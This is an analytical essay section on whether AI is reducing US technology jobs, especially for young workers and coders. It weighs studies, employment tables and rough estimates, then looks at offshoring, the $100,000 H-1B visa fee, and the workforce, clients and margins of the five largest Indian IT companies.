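### Companies that adopted AI

Lichtinger and Hosseini used American résumés and job advertisements to test whether companies that use AI hire fewer junior staff than companies that do not. They count a company as an adopter if it advertises for people with generative AI skills. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 version of their paper shows a decline in junior employment similar to the one in the ADP data.

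The main weakness of these studies is that they use job advertisements to identify companies that have adopted AI. A company can give all its employees a chatbot without advertising for an AI specialist, and one that does advertise may be reorganising in other ways. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also question the use of job advertisements to measure the adoption of general tools.

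In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, IT support and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment up to December 2024, and compared chatbot adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

AI use was widespread. At workplaces that encouraged it and provided tools and training, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. But the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2 percent. None of the 11 occupations had a significant change in either. One reason may be that 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

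The most important result is that young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged AI use did not differ from others in hiring or job cuts. This is strong evidence that something other than companies' own use of chatbots caused the Danish decline.

The study does not entirely rule out an effect of AI. A company that expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring before it adopts any AI. Jobs may also disappear at companies that don't use AI if they lose customers to companies that use it well. The data end before coding agents could do long tasks, so the study is weak evidence about the losses of 2026.

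By contrast, the GitHub Copilot study described earlier found weaker technical hiring at companies that adopted the tool. The results may differ because Copilot is a coding tool rather than a general chatbot.

### What national employment figures show

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University track each occupation's share of all jobs. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the shares of occupations exposed to AI should shrink. The researchers reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the occupational mix had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

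This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it is of little use for judging a small sector. The information sector's yearly loss of 120,000 jobs is less than 0.1 percent of American employment. Even if AI had caused all of it, the national mix of jobs would hardly have changed.

AI could lower pay instead of employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written by two employees of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's usage data. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The effect was largest for low earners and absent for the highest-paid, a group that includes many programmers. The wage finding conflicts with the ADP data, in which base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs, though base pay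 excludes bonuses and shares.

The economist Dean Baker came to a similar conclusion about employment from the latest monthly figures. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, argues that AI's effect is still largely invisible in the industries where it should be greatest:

| Industry | Change in November 2026 | Change over the year | In percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | +1,700 | −15,900 | −4.9% |
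| Publishing, including software | +2,600 | −14,500 | −1.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +14,700 | +103,600 | +1.0% |
| Insurance | −1,400 | −77,200 | −2.6% |

Employment in film had grown for three months in a row. Baker notes that mergers also reduced employment in film and publishing, so AI may account for only part of their losses. Baker considers a substantial loss of jobs to AI plausible in only one large industry, insurance. Unemployment among college graduates fell to 2.4 percent, the lowest since January 2025.

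Baker is right that these figures show no collapse, but they are a limited test. Film and publishing account for 30,400 of the 109,000 jobs that the information sector lost over the year. Baker does not discuss telecommunications, hosting or broadcasting, which lost most of the rest. Employment in professional services grew, but that total includes a loss in computer systems design. The official unemployment rate for graduates covers people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most of the age group in which the ADP data show a decline.

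### The case that AI has already slowed programming jobs

Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve, use public data to make the strongest case that AI has affected employment. Like the Yale researchers, they use the household survey, but they look only at "coders", people in occupations for which programming is an important skill. Coders make up about 3.7 percent of all workers and include software developers, database administrators and some scientists.

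Before ChatGPT was released, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year. Since then, it has grown by about 1 percent a year, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. Because the number of coders has not fallen, employment levels alone do not look alarming.

The slowdown could have happened because coders work in industries that stopped growing. To test this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Suppose 60 of 100 coders work in an industry that grows by 5 percent, and 40 in one that shrinks by 2.5 percent:

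60 × 5% − 40 × 2.5% = +2 coders

If the actual number falls by 1, the industries cannot explain the difference of 3. The demand for coders, or the supply of them, must have fallen compared with their colleagues.

In the real data, this unexplained slowdown was about 3.2 percentage points a year. There was no comparable change in the occupations least exposed to AI. The result also held without the pandemic, the years 2022 and 2023, or computer systems design, where a third or more of coders work. It was less stable under other definitions of coding occupations. Most estimates were still negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

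Over three years, a slowdown of 3 percent a year would add up to:

5,735,000 × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000 coding jobs

Crane and Soto give this figure for scale and do not claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people concerned found other work, including management and other jobs that use programming skills. AI may also create demand elsewhere in the economy, and companies may have hired fewer coders only in anticipation of AI.

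TPRI (2026), a report from a research group at Boston University, gives a more optimistic explanation of the same growth. It argues that demand for software has been elastic enough for better tools to increase the number of developers. This fits the continued rise in the number of coders but does not explain why the rise slowed so much when the tools improved.

Crane and Soto also provide growth rates from the payroll survey:

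| Yearly growth in jobs | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT | Slowdown since before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8 points |
| Information sector | 1.2% | 2.4% | −2.8% | 4.0 points |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% | 4.5 points |
| Software publishing | 8.8% | 10.4% | about 0% | 8.7 points |

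In the table, the information sector has shrunk faster than software publishing and systems design, although a much larger share of jobs in those two industries involves coding. This suggests that AI writing code is not the main cause of the sector's decline. But software publishing has slowed the most, from nearly 9 percent growth a year to none. AI may therefore have had its largest effect there, by preventing growth, even though the industry has barely lost any jobs.

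The right growth rate to expect is itself uncertain, because no industry can grow by 9 percent a year indefinitely and software publishers had just been through a hiring boom.

### Whether exposed jobs weakened too early

The most serious objection to all these findings is that jobs exposed to AI began to weaken before AI could have replaced anyone. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, which found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reached the same conclusion. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, also beginning in 2022.

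Postings come before hires, and hires change total employment only gradually. A fall in postings in the spring of 2022 could therefore reduce employment well after November, and a study that starts in November would attribute the decline to AI. The rise in interest rates that spring is an obvious alternative explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT. Their records for a smaller group of companies go back to 2018. Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, because office workers kept their jobs when restaurants and shops closed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points.

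The paper divides that fall into two parts. The first 13 points undid the pandemic gain by about November 2022. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their position in 2018 and 2019. If the decline had only been a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years.

This is a good argument against the claim that the whole decline was a correction, but a weaker one against causes that began in 2022 and lasted. A company that hired too many graduates in 2021 might hire unusually few for several years, which would temporarily take employment below its old level.

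Adjusting for an existing estimate of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates changed the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Jobs that react strongly to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. However, the estimate comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of scarce investment on software start-ups. Stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

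The paper found almost no change in the gap when it excluded technology companies or, separately, computer occupations. It cites this as evidence against over-hiring in technology and the Section 174 tax rule on software as explanations, since either exclusion should have removed most of the gap if they had caused it.

A general hiring slowdown and remote work are harder to dismiss as explanations. Companies have been hiring little and laying off few people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. People who need a degree start work later, so a hiring freeze affects more of them between the ages of 22 and 25. However, the ADP study found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Remote work may also discourage companies from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI, but it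 explained little in the ADP data. The two teams used different records and different definitions of a junior worker.

The timing in Crane and Soto's data is also ambiguous. A statistical test for sudden changes finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test combined the end of the pandemic and a later effect of AI into a single change. Visually, the gap between coders and their industries did not clearly widen until mid-2024, a more plausible date for companies to have changed their plans.

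They also find support for the over-hiring explanation. By mid-2025, total employment in the industries with many coders was about level with its pre-pandemic trend. Over-hiring could therefore explain why these industries stopped growing, while AI could explain why coders became a smaller share of their workers.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes. Their caution is fair given the dispute over timing. ChatGPT cannot have caused the weakening that preceded its release in November 2022, but the widening of the gap in 2025 and 2026 is increasingly hard to attribute to events in 2022.

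### How much of the sector's loss AI could explain

None of these studies estimates AI's share of the 120,000 jobs that the information sector lost in the year to September 2026, but their results allow rough calculations of how large particular effects could be. Each row in the table applies a result from a wider group to the information sector and assumes that AI caused the whole effect.

| Result applied to the sector | Jobs per year | Compared with the loss of 120,000 |
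|---|---|---|
| Growing gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Slowdown in coding jobs, software publishers and hosting companies only | 12,000 | 10% |
| Less hiring after adopting GitHub Copilot, all companies | up to 23,000 | up to 19% |
| Slowdown in coding jobs, if coders held 36% of all jobs in the sector | 33,000 | 28% |
| The same, with Crane and Soto's highest estimate | 61,000 | 51% |

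The figure for young workers uses the increase in the ADP gap from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026. People aged 22 to 25 hold about 7.6 percent of American jobs. If the share is the same in the information sector, about 217,000 of its 2,859,000 jobs in September 2025 belonged to them. Assuming that all of these jobs were highly exposed, the additional shortfall is:

217,000 ÷ 0.85 × 0.04 ≈ 10,000

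For coding jobs, Crane and Soto estimate that coders make up 36 percent of employees at software publishers and 33 percent at data processing and hosting companies. That is about 384,000 people at current employment levels. A slowdown of 3.2 percent a year comes to 12,000 jobs. Other parts of the sector also employ coders, including search engines, social networks and telephone companies. The 33,000 figure therefore assumes that every industry in the sector has as large a share of coders as software publishing, which is certainly too high:

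2,859,000 × 36% × 3.2% ≈ 33,000

Crane and Soto's highest estimate, a slowdown of 5.9 percent a year, applies to industries with many coders and excludes data from 2022 and 2023. Applying it to the whole sector gives the 61,000 in the last row. This combination is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

The Copilot figure uses that study's upper limit of 0.8 percent of a company's workforce a year. It is the only figure in the table based on a comparison of companies before and after they adopted AI, so it is the most likely to measure a causal effect. But it assumes that every company in the sector, including film studios and telephone companies, responds like the ones in the study.

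The rows overlap because many young workers are coders, so adding them would count some jobs twice. They may also overstate the effect on the sector's total employment, because the estimates for young workers and coders measure how one group did compared with others. If a software company hires an experienced engineer instead of a graduate, or a salesperson instead of a programmer, the gap between the groups widens but the sector has the same number of jobs.

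Yet AI's total effect could be larger than the table suggests. The table leaves out experienced workers in other occupations, such as the sector's 107,000 customer service representatives, and the indirect effect of AI spending on other budgets. Most of the estimates also predate the sector's large losses of August and September 2026, and AI agents have improved quickly since then. If companies have started to lay off experienced staff because of AI, studies of beginners' hiring would miss it. In California, Hyman and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

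## Work moving abroad and the effect on Indian IT companies

Companies can also cut jobs in the United States when they move the work abroad, which is called offshoring. India is an obvious destination because several million people there do technology work for foreign companies. But Kumar says the American decline is likely to hurt India, because its largest IT companies depend heavily on American clients.

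If work moved from the United States to India, Indian IT employment should have grown as American IT employment fell. Indian employment should also have fallen if American companies are instead buying less technology work of every kind.

### American companies' own offices abroad

A company can move work abroad by paying a supplier such as Infosys or by opening its own office there. Nasscom, the Indian IT industry association, and the consultancy Zinnov found that foreign companies had about 1,700 such offices in India in the year to March 2024, with 1.9 million staff. The offices' yearly revenue, mostly payments from their parent companies, had grown from about $40 billion to $65 billion in five years. Nasscom and Zinnov expected the offices to employ 2.5 million to 2.8 million people by 2030, which implies 100,000 to 150,000 new jobs a year.

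That is about as many jobs as the US information sector loses in a year, so offshoring is large enough to matter. But the offices belong to companies from many countries and industries, including banks and retailers. If an American bank moves a programming job from Ohio to Hyderabad, employment falls in finance, not in the information sector. Many of the jobs in India also never existed in the United States, because the companies would not have paid American salaries for them.

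Microsoft is one of the few large technology companies that report their American and foreign staff separately. In June 2022 it had 122,000 employees in the United States and 99,000 abroad. By June 2025 it had 125,000 and 103,000, so the American share fell only slightly, from 55.2 to 54.8 percent. Microsoft was therefore not replacing American staff with foreign staff on any significant scale over that period. The figures predate its July 2025 layoffs and the sector's faster job losses in 2026.

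Offshoring alone also cannot easily explain which industries lost jobs. Custom programming is among the easiest work to move abroad, yet computer systems design, the industry that includes it, has shrunk much less than the information sector. Telecommunications lost the most jobs, and although its call centres could move, many of its workers install and repair equipment on site. Film may be the clearest case of work going abroad within the information sector, since studios have shifted productions to cheaper countries.

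Tax law has favoured American staff since 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic software development but not for foreign development. A company that pays $1 million for development in India can deduct only about $33,000 in the first year. This should have discouraged offshoring in 2026, when the sector's job losses sped up.

### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B visa allows American employers to bring in skilled foreign workers for three to six years. The government offers 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, as Raymond explains in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). Employers used to pay about $2,000 to $5,000 per visa. In September 2025, President Donald Trump added a $100,000 fee, arguing that employers had used the visas to replace Americans with cheaper workers. The fee does not apply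 to standard renewals or, generally, to foreigners already in the country on student visas, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*.

Whether the fee creates jobs for Americans depends on the employer's next-best option. Suppose a company would pay $120,000 a year for an engineer on a visa, $140,000 for an American, and $130,000 for an engineer in India, including the extra expense of working at a distance. Without the fee, the company would hire the visa holder.

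Over a three-year stay, the fee adds about $33,000 a year, which raises the cost of the visa holder to $153,000, and the company moves the job to India. If the job needs someone on site, so that doing it from India would cost $150,000, the company hires the American instead. Over a six-year stay, the fee adds only about $17,000 a year, so the visa holder costs $137,000 and is still cheaper than the American.

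Earlier visa limits led companies to hire abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals employed about 0.4 more people at their foreign offices for each H-1B visa they could not get, and the most international companies employed about 0.9 more. Much of the hiring was in India, China and Canada.

Trump said in a proclamation that the H-1B visa fee his administration introduced in 2025 had reduced registrations by large IT outsourcing firms by 92 percent, as Kulkarni reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (2026). A registration is an entry in the visa lottery, so the figure does not count workers. The government also changed the lottery in early 2026 to favour better-paid jobs, which would have discouraged outsourcing firms even without the fee. Raymond reports that few employers have paid the fee.

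Companies seem to have responded to stricter visa policies both by hiring in the United States and by expanding in India. The policies forced Indian IT companies to hire more people locally in the United States on a part-time basis, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Pavithran reports that Alphabet and other large users of the visa have moved to expand in India. Neither article says how many jobs were involved. Most of the outsourcing firms' American staff are probably counted under computer systems design, so changes in their number would hardly affect employment in the information sector.

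The fee's legal status is unsettled. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. He found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised, and on July 24 an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling. In September, Trump nevertheless extended the order imposing the fee until September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

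A second federal judge then blocked the fee, as Ramesh reported on October 1 in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (2026). The California judge found that the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. But a White House spokesperson said that a judge in Washington had upheld a nearly identical order, according to California Telegraph's *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000 H-1B fee*.

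The administration is also seeking a permanent fee that would not depend on the order. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposal from August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the yearly limit. That would apparently include foreign students, who are mostly exempt now. The department expects to raise $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions, according to IANS's *US proposes $103,265 fee for H-1B visas* (2026). The department's estimate assumes employers would still use the full quota at that price.

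### The five Indian companies' workforce

Kumar's warning concerns Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, which together employ about 1.5 million people. Kumar takes their workforce figures, including a fall of about 69,000 in the financial year to March 2024, from unnamed media reports. The companies' own headcounts match that fall, with a net loss of 69,167. Infosys shrank by 25,994, Wipro by 24,516, TCS by 13,249 and Tech Mahindra by 6,945, while HCLTech grew by 1,537.

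The table shows the five companies' figures alongside the information sector's. The periods in each row overlap but do not match, because Indian financial years run from April to March.

| Indian financial period | Five companies | US information sector, year to November |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 (FY24) | −69,000 | −153,000 (2023) |
| April 2024 to March 2025 (FY25) | +12,718 | −77,000 (2024) |
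| April 2025 to March 2026 (FY26) | −6,981 | −37,000 (2025) |
| April to September 2026 | +16,055 | −109,000 (2026) |

Both workforces shrank sharply in 2023, which fits a shared cause, such as the end of the pandemic boom, better than a transfer of jobs from one country to the other. The Indian companies then shrank slightly when American job losses eased, and grew when those losses sped up. Four periods are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that falling American employment predicts falling employment at these companies.

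The contrast continued from July to September 2026, when HCLTech added 6,450 people, bringing its workforce to a record 230,339, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Infosys added 4,480, TCS 4,258 and Tech Mahindra 1,928, while Wipro's workforce fell. The four growing companies gained 17,116 people in total, while the US information sector lost 24,000 jobs by Kumar's count, or 28,000 after the November revision.

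Gaurav Vasu, who heads the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that this growth was not a sign of revival. He put the half-year gain at only 11,000 to 12,000 and said that a full-year gain of 30,000 to 40,000 would be the lowest in a decade. Kumar's figures contradict that last claim, since a gain of that size would be the best in four years.

New graduates account for all of the headcount growth. Infosys hired 8,000 of them in the half-year, HCLTech 7,192 and Wipro 1,000. TCS took on another 10,000, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). That makes about 26,000 graduates, but the five companies' total workforce grew by 16,055, so departures of experienced staff must have exceeded hires by at least 10,000.

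Neeti Sharma of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that layoffs were exceeding replacement hiring among people with 5 to 12 years of experience. The affected jobs are in manual testing, software maintenance and technical support, where AI reduces routine work. According to Sharma, hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16 percent a year, although IT hiring as a whole has fallen by 3 percent.

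This is the reverse of the American pattern in the ADP payroll data, where employment fell among beginners but not among experienced workers. Indian companies may be using AI to let beginners do work that used to require experience. Or they may simply be replacing expensive staff with cheaper staff, which doesn't require AI.

### Who buys from the Indian companies

Kumar's argument works only if the American companies losing staff are important clients of the Indian ones, and mostly they are not. Banks, insurers and other financial companies provide roughly a third of revenue at TCS and Wipro, more than a quarter at Infosys and about a fifth at HCLTech. Much of the rest comes from manufacturers, retailers, and energy and health companies. Tech Mahindra is the exception, with about a third of its revenue from communications companies.

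The effect of a decline in the information sector should therefore be small. Suppose an Indian company earns half its revenue in the United States, and a fifth of that from telecommunications, media and software clients. If those clients cut their orders by 4.2 percent, as much as the sector cut its employment in the year to October, the company's revenue falls by:

50% × 20% × 4.2% ≈ 0.4%

If such clients provided half of the American revenue, which is closer to Tech Mahindra's position, the fall would be about 1 percent.

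Indian IT companies' orders need not fall when American IT employment does. A telephone company that lays off its own programmers may pay Infosys to do their work, which lowers American employment and raises Indian revenue. The technology budgets of American banks would be a better guide to the outlook for these companies than the number of jobs in the information sector. Demand from financial clients helped the companies through a weak quarter from July to September, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

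### AI's effect on prices and staffing

AI threatens the Indian companies more directly, because clients expect to pay less for work that takes less time. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists pressure from AI on prices and productivity among the causes of weak demand, along with economic and political uncertainty.

A hypothetical $100 contract that costs an IT company $76 in wages earns it $24, a margin of 24 percent. If AI reduces the staff needed by a fifth, wages fall to about $61, and the company would earn about $39 at the old price. But if the client negotiates the price down to $80, the profit is only about $19 and the margin is 24 percent again. The company then needs a quarter more work to restore its revenue.

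A company's margin can therefore stay stable even as its prices fall. In the latest quarter, TCS kept its margin at 24 percent and Infosys at 21 percent. Dhruvaraj's *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026) attributes the industry's steady margins partly to higher productivity from AI. Those figures don't show how much of the saving went to clients.

Revenue is still growing, though slowly. Compared with the previous quarter and adjusted for exchange rates, it rose by 2.3 percent at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Wipro's was flat. TCS put its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its total, but the companies define AI revenue differently. Some of the AI work may also replace older work for the same clients.

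In the latest quarter, the workforce grew by 2.9 percent at HCLTech and 0.7 percent at TCS, slightly faster than revenue at both. If AI allowed these companies to do more with fewer people, revenue should grow faster than staff. Vasu likewise said the relation between staff and revenue was still largely linear.

One quarter is weak evidence, however, because companies hire before the new staff bring in money. TCS's chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, told analysts that the company had deliberately built up a larger "bench", meaning employees waiting for a project, and had hired more subcontractors to meet immediate needs. If AI then does much of the work TCS hired these people to do, the company can cut staff again by hiring fewer graduates in later years.
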